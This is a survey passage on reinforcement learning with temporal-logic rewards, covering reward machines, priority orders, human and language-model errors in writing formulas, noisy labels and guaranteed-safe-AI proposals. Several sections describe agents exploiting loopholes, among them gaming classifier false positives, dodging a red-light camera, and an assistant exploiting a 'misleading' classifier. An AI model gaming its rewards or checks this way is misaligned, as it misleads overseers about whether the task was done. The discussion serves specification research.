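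For training, Bester and colleagues extend CRM, the method that learns from machine states the agent is not in. After each step, their counterfactual Q-learning updates the estimates for every working state and every counter value. One counter that goes up to 100 requires about 200 updates per step, and two such counters require about 20,000. Counterfactual Q-learning converges under the same conditions as Q-learning.

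In 40 trials on the letter grid, it needed fewer samples than CRM with ordinary reward machines. But the comparison used a separate reward machine and policy for each N. One larger machine covering every N up to a limit could have shared experience between them. In another task, the agent had to collect all the mail in an office, make one coffee for each recipient and deliver both. The counting automaton had three working states however much mail there was, while the reward machine grew with the maximum amount of mail.

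Counters are poorly suited to recording the order of events. Suppose an agent has to find a treasure in a maze and return by the same path. A counting automaton can store the path as a number in base 4, with one digit per move, but ten moves give about a million possible values. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) uses a stack instead. The machine puts each move on top of the stack and removes it when the agent retraces that move. The agent only has to see the top of the stack to choose its next move.

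An agent that saw only the top of the stack learned the task in mazes of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells. An agent that saw the whole stack and one that used a counting automaton with plain Q-learning succeeded only in the smallest maze. Counterfactual Q-learning never succeeded in the mazes, probably because it had to update so many counter values. On the letter grid, where counting is enough, counterfactual Q-learning did about as well as the agent that saw the top of the stack.

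### Events that carry data

The events of a counting automaton are still true or false. The Runtime Monitoring Language (RML), which engineers use to check running software, also accepts events that contain numbers or text. Donnelly and colleagues use it to write rewards. A formula can store a value from one event and compare it with a later one, for example to require that a robot that has moved some distance north then moves the same distance south. In simplified notation, the parcel task starts with Load(1) and has two rules:

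- Load(n): one pick-up, then either Load(n + 1) or Deliver(n)
- Deliver(n): one delivery, then Deliver(n − 1) if n is above 1

After each event, the monitor replaces the formula with whatever remains to be done, and this remainder becomes part of the agent's state. Because n can grow without limit, there can be infinitely many remainders, and tabular Q-learning is then not guaranteed to converge. Donnelly and colleagues leave open which questions about RML formulas are decidable. Formulas that can raise, lower and test numbers seem able to simulate a two-counter machine, so a general decision procedure seems unlikely.

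They trained agents with tabular Q-learning on tasks with finitely many remainders. The agent received 100 for success, −40 for failure and 10 whenever the remainder changed. Rewarding every change would be risky in the parcel task, where each pick-up changes n. With their discount factor of 0.9, a robot that picks up a parcel at every step forever gets a return of 100, while one that picks up a single parcel and delivers it five steps later gets about 75. Potential-based shaping would not create this incentive to keep picking up parcels instead of delivering them.

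In the main experiment, the letter A showed a number N from 1 to 10, and the agent then had to visit B, then C, and then make N visits to D. Over 20 runs for each N, the RML agents learned the task for every value. Agents with counting automata failed whenever N was above 3, but only because the researchers had not defined events for larger numbers. For N up to 3, counterfactual Q-learning was faster than RML. The experiment therefore doesn't show that RML counts better, but it does show that RML saves the designer from listing every possible event.

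Donnelly and colleagues also claim that counting automata need more branches as M grows for the rule "if A occurred fewer than M times, go to C, otherwise go to D". This is wrong, because a single counter that counts down is enough. The first A sets the counter to M − 1, and each later A subtracts 1 until the counter reaches zero. When B appears, the counter is zero if and only if A occurred at least M times. The machine has the same number of states for every M, although the learner still has to distinguish the counter values.

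### First-order atoms

*Do It for HER* adds data to the atoms of a formula. In an ordinary LTLf specification, *at_parcel* is just a name, and somebody has to write a program that decides when it is true. In LTLf modulo theories, the designer can write the condition itself:

(x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² < r² ∧ id = "H123" ∧ weight < 10

This is true if the robot is within distance r of (x₀, y₀), the parcel has the right label, and the parcel weighs less than 10. Atoms can also contain "for all" and "there exists". The symbolic reward machines in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) similarly test the environment's state directly instead of using a labelling function.

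The full logic can also compare a variable's present value with its next value, for example to require that a load gets heavier. This makes it undecidable in general whether any run satisfies a formula. If the background theory, such as real arithmetic, is decidable, a program can confirm that a formula is satisfiable, but it may run forever on an unsatisfiable one.

*Do It for HER* therefore removes comparisons between time steps. Software can then replace each first-order condition with a single letter and translate the resulting formula into a finite automaton. At each step, an SMT solver, which decides logical formulas about numbers and other data, determines which letters are true. If the first-order theory is decidable, so is this restricted logic.

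The restriction also removes much of what RML offers. The temporal part is again ordinary LTLf, so it can't count an unbounded number of parcels. It can require the robot to deliver the same parcel it picked up only if the designer lists every possible label.

The paper combines CRM with hindsight experience replay (HER), which learns from a failed attempt by treating the state the agent reached as if it had been the goal. Both were used with DDPG, the deep learning algorithm from the Half-Cheetah tests. In the hardest of four parking tasks, a car had to pass two checkpoints in either order and then park in a given position and direction. Over 20 runs, only the combined method learned a successful policy. On easier tasks, CRM or HER alone sometimes did as well, and no method was clearly best with a simulated two-jointed arm. All these formulas used plain numerical inequalities, without quantifiers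 or labels, so the experiments test the learning method more than the richer logic.

### Weights on several formulas

One remedy for LTL's limits is to give each formula a weight and maximize the weighted sum of the formulas' satisfaction probabilities. *Multi-objective ω-Regular Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) extends the earlier terminal-state method to such sums, so that standard algorithms can learn from a single reward.

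One of their examples has two coins, which show heads with probability 1/12 and 1/4. The agent can flip both up to four times, or simply set both to heads. The first coin should never show heads, which has weight a, and the second should eventually show heads, which has weight 1 − a. The best choice depends on a:

| Agent's choice | First coin never heads | Second coin eventually heads | Best for a |
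|---|---|---|---|
| no flips | 1 | 0 | above 0.75 |
| one flip | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.71 to 0.75 |
| two flips | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.67 to 0.71 |
| three flips | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.62 to 0.67 |
| four flips | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.31 to 0.62 |
| set both to heads | 0 | 1 | below 0.31 |

The behaviour changes several times as the weight rises from 0.62 to 0.75, but stays the same between 0.31 and 0.62. A designer can't foresee this from the formulas alone, so it makes sense to train with many weights and compare the resulting probabilities.

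### Strict priorities

With a strict priority order, the agent maximizes the probability of the most important formula and uses the next one only to choose between policies that tie. Suppose the warehouse robot should never enter the hazard, G ¬*hazard*, and should also reach its goal within 20 steps. It can take either of two routes:

| Route | Avoids the hazard | Arrives on time | Sum with equal weights | Sum with weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
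|---|---|---|---|---|
| wide | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.645 | 0.852 |
| narrow | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.875 | 0.830 |

With equal weights, the agent takes the narrow route and enters the hazard in one run out of five. It takes the wide route only if the weight on safety is above about 0.77. If safety is the first priority, it takes the wide route no matter how late that makes it.

The same strictness can be unreasonable. If a third route avoided the hazard with probability 0.9901 but almost never arrived on time, the robot would have to take it. In the coin example, giving priority to the first coin means never flipping at all.

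The order of the goals also matters. In a grid world from Hahn and colleagues, a robot has to keep visiting certain fields, avoid dangerous ones and eventually recharge. Each move covers two cells with probability p and otherwise one cell, if there is room. For p = 0.5, if the visits come first, safety second and charging third, the robot achieves these goals with probabilities 1, 0.75 and 0.25, respectively. If safety comes first, the robot is always safe but keeps up its visits with probability only 0.5. If the visits come first and the other two goals have equal weight, the robot always recharges but avoids danger with probability only 0.5. On a smaller grid, where the robot can't complete its visits without risk, putting them first makes it certain to enter a dangerous field eventually.

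Subramani and colleagues showed that no single number per policy can reproduce every such ranking. In a particular finite environment, a large enough weight on safety can still make the same policy optimal. If the smallest nonzero difference in safety between deterministic policies is at least 0.001, a safety weight more than 1,000 times the punctuality weight is enough. But the designer doesn't know this difference, just as they don't know the thresholds for discount factors.

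### Learning a priority order

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) avoids choosing a weight by learning a separate table of estimates for each reward. In each state, the agent keeps the actions whose estimate for the first reward is within a tolerance τ of the best, and chooses among them by the second reward. Learned estimates are almost never exactly equal, so without the tolerance, random errors would decide between equally safe actions and the second reward would have no effect.

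The tolerance τ must be small enough not to hide real differences in safety. The convergence theorem requires it to be smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions in the same state. Taken literally, this rules out exact ties, which are the only cases where a lower priority matters, so the condition presumably applies only to actions with unequal values. Even then, nobody can calculate the bound in advance.

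For any τ, the policy's final shortfall on the first reward is at most τ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.001, this bound is 0.1, so an agent that accepts a tiny loss of safety at every decision can lose a noticeable amount over a whole run.

In tests on random environments with 256 or 512 states, training time grew more slowly than the number of rewards. The safety experiments, with ten runs per environment, gave mixed results. In a grid world with unsafe squares and random slips, the version based on separate value estimates was the safest method but never earned any reward for reaching the goal. Two versions that adjust the policy directly were about as safe as the better competing methods and earned the most reward. In a traffic simulation, every method had about as many collisions as a random driver but learned to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues describe this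 as failing gracefully, although avoiding collisions was supposed to take priority over reaching the destination. Their methods do not guarantee safety during training.

Setting a minimum level of safety instead, like the earlier threshold of 0.95, requires some idea of what level is achievable. It also makes decisions in different places depend on each other, because a risk in one corridor may be acceptable only if the robot avoids risks elsewhere. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) proves that when rewards have strict priorities, there is always a policy that depends only on the current state and is optimal from every starting state. Constraints such as a minimum safety level don't guarantee that such a policy exists. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) reports that earlier methods combining priorities with thresholds had no guarantees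 and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

### Earning reward within an LTL constraint

The first priority can also be a formula about endless behaviour, and the second an ordinary reward. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* maximizes a long-run average reward among the policies most likely to satisfy an absolute liveness formula, such as G F *dock*. The method provably converges if the agent can get from any state to any other. In such an environment, the best satisfaction probability for these formulas is 0 or 1, so the first priority never involves a choice between, say, 0.99 and 0.98.

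Safety formulas are not in this class, because a single accident violates G ¬*hazard* permanently. Putting an F in front gives F G ¬*hazard*, which the method can handle, but this formula allows any finite number of accidents.

The reward can also make the robot neglect a goal while still formally satisfying it. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each step at a conveyor belt, and a trip to the dock and back takes 10 steps. Its average reward is 0.99 if it makes the trip once every 1,000 steps, and 0.99999 if it makes the trip once every million steps. Both policies satisfy G F *dock*, and the robot can always do better by waiting longer. No policy with finite memory is optimal, but a policy that keeps lengthening the gaps between visits reaches an average of 1. A designer who wants regular visits can require that, from some point on, the robot always returns within 1,000 steps. This requirement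 is still an absolute liveness formula.

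## Writing the formula, checking it and keeping the agent from exploiting it

Even if the reward matches the formula exactly, the agent learns the wrong task when the designer writes the wrong formula or the labelling function marks a goal where there is none.

### How people read and write temporal formulas

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, began their study after a speaker at a research talk explained LTL incorrectly and nobody in the audience noticed. They surveyed students on a logic course and researchers who already knew some LTL. A first round with 90 students produced the questions, and three later groups answered a selection of them:

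| Group | Wrong answers, LTL into English | Wrong answers, English into LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students explaining their reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |

Writing formulas, which a reward designer has to do, was much harder than reading them. The researchers' figure is less certain because each researcher answered only two writing questions.

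The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out a G. Suppose a robot must go to the dock after every visit to the shelf, which is written G(*shelf* → F *dock*). Without the G, the formula *shelf* → F *dock* applies only to step 0. A robot that starts anywhere except the shelf satisfies it no matter what it does next, so an agent trained on this formula gets the full reward for standing still.

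Many participants also thought that φ U ψ can be true even if ψ never happens. Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 made this mistake when translating formulas into English. A designer with the same misunderstanding might write ¬*hazard* U *goal* as a pure safety rule, but a robot that stays safely at home and never reaches the goal would violate it.

Some participants made a subtler error with events that should happen exactly once. They wrote F(p ∧ X G ¬p), which only requires p to have a last occurrence. *Perfect Observability is a Myth* (Verma, Shah and colleagues, 2021), a published paper on noisy labels, contains the same error. It uses an equivalent formula for visiting a corner "only once", but a robot that visits the corner five times and then stays away also satisfies it.

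Understanding a formula's consequences is harder still. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people positions from a game of capture the flag on a grid, each with an STL specification for the blue team. Participants had to decide whether the specification was valid, meaning that every plan satisfying it would win, or whether some satisfying plan could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it. They judged 30 cases each and were right 45 percent of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50 percent.

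The participants tended to approve specifications, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. For a reward designer this is the more dangerous mistake, because it means approving a formula with a loophole. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better but were especially prone to overconfidence. Rewriting the formulas as indented English or decision trees made no significant difference.

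The task required people to consider every possible plan, which a program can do more reliably, so the low scores don't show that people can't understand individual formulas. But they count against the common claim that a specification is safe to use because people can read it. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal-logic specifications as interpretable, and none had tested this on anyone but its own authors.

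### Language models as translators

A designer can also describe the task in English and have a language model write the formula. Schön, Banse and colleagues tested this on three sets of instructions in November 2026 (*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*). They counted a formula as correct if Spot, a program for working with LTL and automata, found it equivalent to a reference formula, even if the two were written differently.

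| Instructions | Test cases | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Small local translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot errands with numbered places and objects | 678 | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% |
| Nested requirements about coloured regions | 1,992 | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% |
| Commands for a mine rover | 599 | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

The small translator has about 421 million parameters and can run on a robot's computer. For errands and rover commands, it answers fixed questions, such as whether the instruction names a place to avoid, and a program assembles the answers into a formula. For nested requirements, it chooses the formula's symbols level by level. The result is always a well-formed formula, but it may be the wrong one. The rover commands were probably easiest because the researchers had fixed all 36 atoms and eleven families of requirements in advance.

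In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) studied how a formula's complexity affects the accuracy of translating English into temporal logic. They generated 1,475 random formulas, some with as many as 80 symbols, and had language models paraphrase them in English. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.7, translated 69 percent correctly when the prompt included examples. Accuracy fell as the formulas became larger and more deeply nested, while the length of the English sentence mattered less. Random formulas of this size are much more complicated than most real instructions, so the model would probably do better on everyday tasks.

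Connecting the words to a particular environment was also difficult. When Bayat and colleagues turned their abstract sentences into instructions for a robot among coloured regions, the same model's accuracy was only 48 percent. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) also found a severe drop in accuracy when translators had to link atoms to conditions in a concrete world.

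Some of the errors were in the benchmark's English paraphrases, which language models had written under instructions to preserve the exact meaning. Bayat and colleagues reviewed the paraphrases that every model had translated incorrectly and rewrote 29 percent of all the paraphrases in the benchmark. This raised the average success rate by 9 to 11 percentage points.

The steps after translation were far more reliable. When the model had translated a requirement correctly and the software could handle it, the software found a controller in 97 percent of cases, and every controller it found satisfied its formula. The software would have been just as reliable at producing controllers that satisfied an incorrect formula.

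### Checking a formula without a reference

Spot can check a translation against a reference formula, but a user who already had one wouldn't need the translation. In the system of Bayat and colleagues, fixed rules turn the translated formula back into English, and the user has to approve this English version before the software computes a controller. A language model also writes an explanation, but the approval depends only on the rule-based version. This is sensible because a model that misunderstood the instruction might repeat the mistake in its explanation.

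*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) has language models explain which part of a requirement each part of the formula represents. It also discusses a tool that draws formulas as timelines. These explanations and timelines may help people notice a missing G, but Siu and colleagues' experiment suggests that a clearer presentation alone won't help them find loopholes.

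Another approach shows the user examples of behaviour instead of formulas. The program in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) keeps a list of all LTLf formulas up to a certain size that are consistent with the user's answers so far. It picks two of them, finds a run that satisfies only one, and asks the user whether that run is acceptable. Each answer eliminates at least one formula.

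In one example, a robot has to deliver each object before picking up another. At one point the program is choosing between

G(*pickup* → F X *deliver*) and G(*pickup* → X(¬*pickup* U *deliver*))

It shows the user a run with two pick-ups followed by one delivery. The user rejects the run, which rules out the first formula. Without the question, the user might never have thought of this loophole.

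Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target formulas. When the program compared all the remaining candidates, it found every target, using ten initial labelled runs and then an average of 6.2 questions. Some tests started with up to 5.1 million candidates. Hints in ordinary language, such as "the object should be delivered after a pick-up", reduced the number of questions by up to 16 percent.

A simulated user gave all the answers and never made a mistake. A single wrong answer from a real user would permanently remove the intended formula from the list. The guarantee also requires the intended formula to be among the candidates, so it doesn't cover requirements that LTLf cannot express.

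### Labels that the agent can fool

A correct formula is not enough if the labels are wrong. *PlatoLTL* notes that most research on reinforcement learning with LTL assumes that the labelling function is always correct. A real robot would have to estimate the labels from cameras and other sensors.

Even an accurate detector can be misleading when the event is rare. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, consider an office with 108 cells, two of which have a coffee machine. The detector is right 99 percent of the time, both where there is a machine and where there isn't. If it reports a machine in a randomly chosen cell, the probability that there really is one is

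(0.99 × 2) / (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) ≈ 0.65

A trained agent makes this worse because it doesn't choose cells at random. Suppose a warehouse has 400 cells, four of them in the goal region. A classifier recognises all four but also reports *goal* in 1 percent of the others, which is about four cells. These errors are permanent, perhaps because a reflection on the floor looks like the goal marking. If half of the other cells are closer to the robot's starting point than the goal region, and the four errors are in random places, the chance that at least one is closer than the goal is

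1 − (½)⁴ ≈ 94 percent

With a discounted reward for F *goal*, the robot learns to drive to the nearest cell that the classifier labels as the goal. As a result, a classifier that is wrong in 1 percent of cells keeps the robot from ever reaching the real goal in 94 percent of such warehouses, although the robot's recorded success rate is perfect.

If the errors are instead random at each step, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent, a robot that stays still for 100 steps has a 63 percent chance of being credited with reaching its goal. The same error rate for *hazard* would make a safe robot fail G ¬*hazard* in 63 percent of 100-step runs. Requiring three reports of *goal* in a row would almost eliminate false successes from random errors, but it wouldn't help with the reflection, which causes a false report every time.

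### Learning with uncertain labels

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways for an agent to estimate the state of its reward machine. In the simplest test, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it can't reliably distinguish gold from pyrite, a worthless mineral that looks similar.

The first method treats a label as true if its probability is at least 50 percent. The robot assigned a 60 percent chance of containing gold to a nearby cell that actually contained pyrite. It often dug there and then went straight to the depot.

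Another method keeps track of probabilities but treats every reading as independent. If the robot digs k times in a cell with a 30 percent chance of gold, its belief that it has found gold becomes 1 − 0.7ᵏ, or 97 percent after ten attempts. But the cell either contains gold or it doesn't, so the probability should stay at 30 percent. The robot learned to dig repeatedly in the same place.

The most successful method estimates the reward machine's state from the whole history, so it can account for related readings. With this method, the robot dug in several different cells. In all four test environments, an agent using the method performed about as well as one that knew the true labels, while an agent with a general-purpose memory and no reward machine made little progress.

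A driving task showed that the cruder methods can be dangerous. The agent had a forward-facing camera and had to stop at red lights. With the 50 percent rule, it often reversed through the junction, so its camera couldn't see the light.

All these agents received the true rewards during training and were uncertain only about the labels. The results show how an agent can act sensibly on imperfect information, but not how to protect a reward that the classifier computes. The best method also learned from 2,000 episodes per environment that included the correct machine states, except in the gold task.

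Parac and colleagues learn the reward machine itself from noisy labels. Their program uses the detector's probabilities to sample sequences of events that may have occurred, then looks for a simple machine that explains the most reliable ones. Agents trained this way did about as well as agents with handwritten reward machines. But the method assumes that the agent knows for certain whether each episode ended in success or failure, so in the warehouse somebody would have to confirm that the robot had arrived.

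Verma and colleagues instead subtract some reward when the classifier's confidence is between 50 and 90 percent. On a small grid where an agent could visit either of two corners, it chose the one the classifier recognised more reliably. The method failed in the video game Breakout, even after 2.8 million frames of training. It also depends on the classifier being unsure when it is wrong. If the classifier labelled a reflection as *goal* with 95 percent confidence, the robot would lose no reward.

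### Refining specifications that are too coarse

A formula can be correct and still give the learner too little guidance. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, present AutoSpec, a program that makes such specifications more detailed. It works with SpectRL, a language for tasks made up of steps such as "reach this region while staying inside that one". When the agent learns one of the steps poorly, AutoSpec looks at its successful and failed attempts and tries four kinds of change in turn. The researchers tested each of them on a navigation problem designed to need it:

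| Problem | Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the target region is a trap | shrink the target to the part that successful runs reached | 15% | 85% |
| The shortest route has a dangerous passage | forbid the area where runs failed | 30% | 75% |
| The route is too long to learn in one piece | add an intermediate target | 20% | 90% |
| The goal is out of reach from some starting points | keep only starting points that led to success | 40% | 80% |
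| The direct route is blocked | connect to another route in the specification | 0% | not reported |

The first two rows are variants of the same kind of change. In a larger test with 100 rooms and random walls, AutoSpec raised the success rate from about 20 to 60 percent and increased training time from roughly 240 to 390 seconds.

AutoSpec needs some successful attempts to learn from. It failed on a 100-room task when combined with a different learning algorithm, which explored all the steps at once, because the agent never completed several of them.

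Every run that satisfies AutoSpec's refined specification provably satisfies the original too, so the agent can't succeed at the new task by breaking the old rules. But this guarantee doesn't protect against mistakes in the original. If a reflection counts as the goal and most successful runs end there, AutoSpec may shrink the target region to the area around the reflection.

### What a proof can cover

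Supporters of formal specifications want to use them to verify AI systems as well as to supply rewards. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and others, proposes AI systems with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification in that model. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded research on this idea through its Safeguarded AI programme, but has since revised the programme's thesis and narrowed its focus.

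Temporal logic suits such a plan in several ways. A designer can add a rule to a true-or-false specification with an "and", without choosing new weights for the existing rules. An auditor can check whether the formula allows a robot to stand still forever by having a program search all possible runs for an example. Participants in the capture-the-flag study often got this kind of question wrong. A model checker can also compute the probability that a policy satisfies the formula when the transition probabilities are known.

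The main objection is that most of what people want has no agreed atoms. A warehouse operator can define *hazard* as an area on a map. For an assistant that should never mislead its users, the formula G ¬*misleading* is easy to write and precise about "always", but somebody still has to decide which answers are misleading. People will disagree about many cases, and a classifier trained on their judgements will make errors that the assistant can learn to exploit. A proof that the assistant satisfies the formula would show only that the classifier never labels its answers misleading in the modelled world.

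This objection applies much more strongly to general-purpose assistants than to machines with a limited job. The mine rover's 36 atoms cover where it may go and when it must leave a blasting area, though not everything its operators care about. A designer can state those requirements as formulas and use an ordinary reward for the rest. Extending such guarantees to an assistant's whole behaviour would require agreed definitions of harm and deception, which temporal logic doesn't provide.

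### Training language-model agents

So far, researchers have used language models with temporal logic mainly to translate instructions into formulas and sometimes to label states. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o, without special training, labelled images from their driving task almost as well as a purpose-built classifier. Schön and colleagues trained small translation models on pairs of instructions and formulas rather than with temporal-logic rewards.

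*Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (2023) comes closer to using formulas as rewards. A language model wrote plans for driving tasks, and software turned each plan into an automaton and checked it against a list of temporal-logic rules. Plans that satisfied more rules ranked higher, and the researchers trained the model further on these rankings. The share of rules that the plans satisfied rose from 60 to 90 percent. But this method ranks written plans for narrow tasks, which is still far from rewarding a general-purpose agent for how it carries out long and varied work.

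Agents that use software tools would be a natural place to try this, because computer logs already record many events exactly. For example, an agent that must not delete a file before backing it up should satisfy

G ¬*delete* ∨ (¬*delete* U *backup*)

The first half of the formula covers an agent that never deletes anything and so needs no backup. Both atoms can come directly from the log, so the agent has no image classifier to fool. It could still satisfy the formula by backing up an empty folder, unless *backup* also requires a check of the copy's contents.
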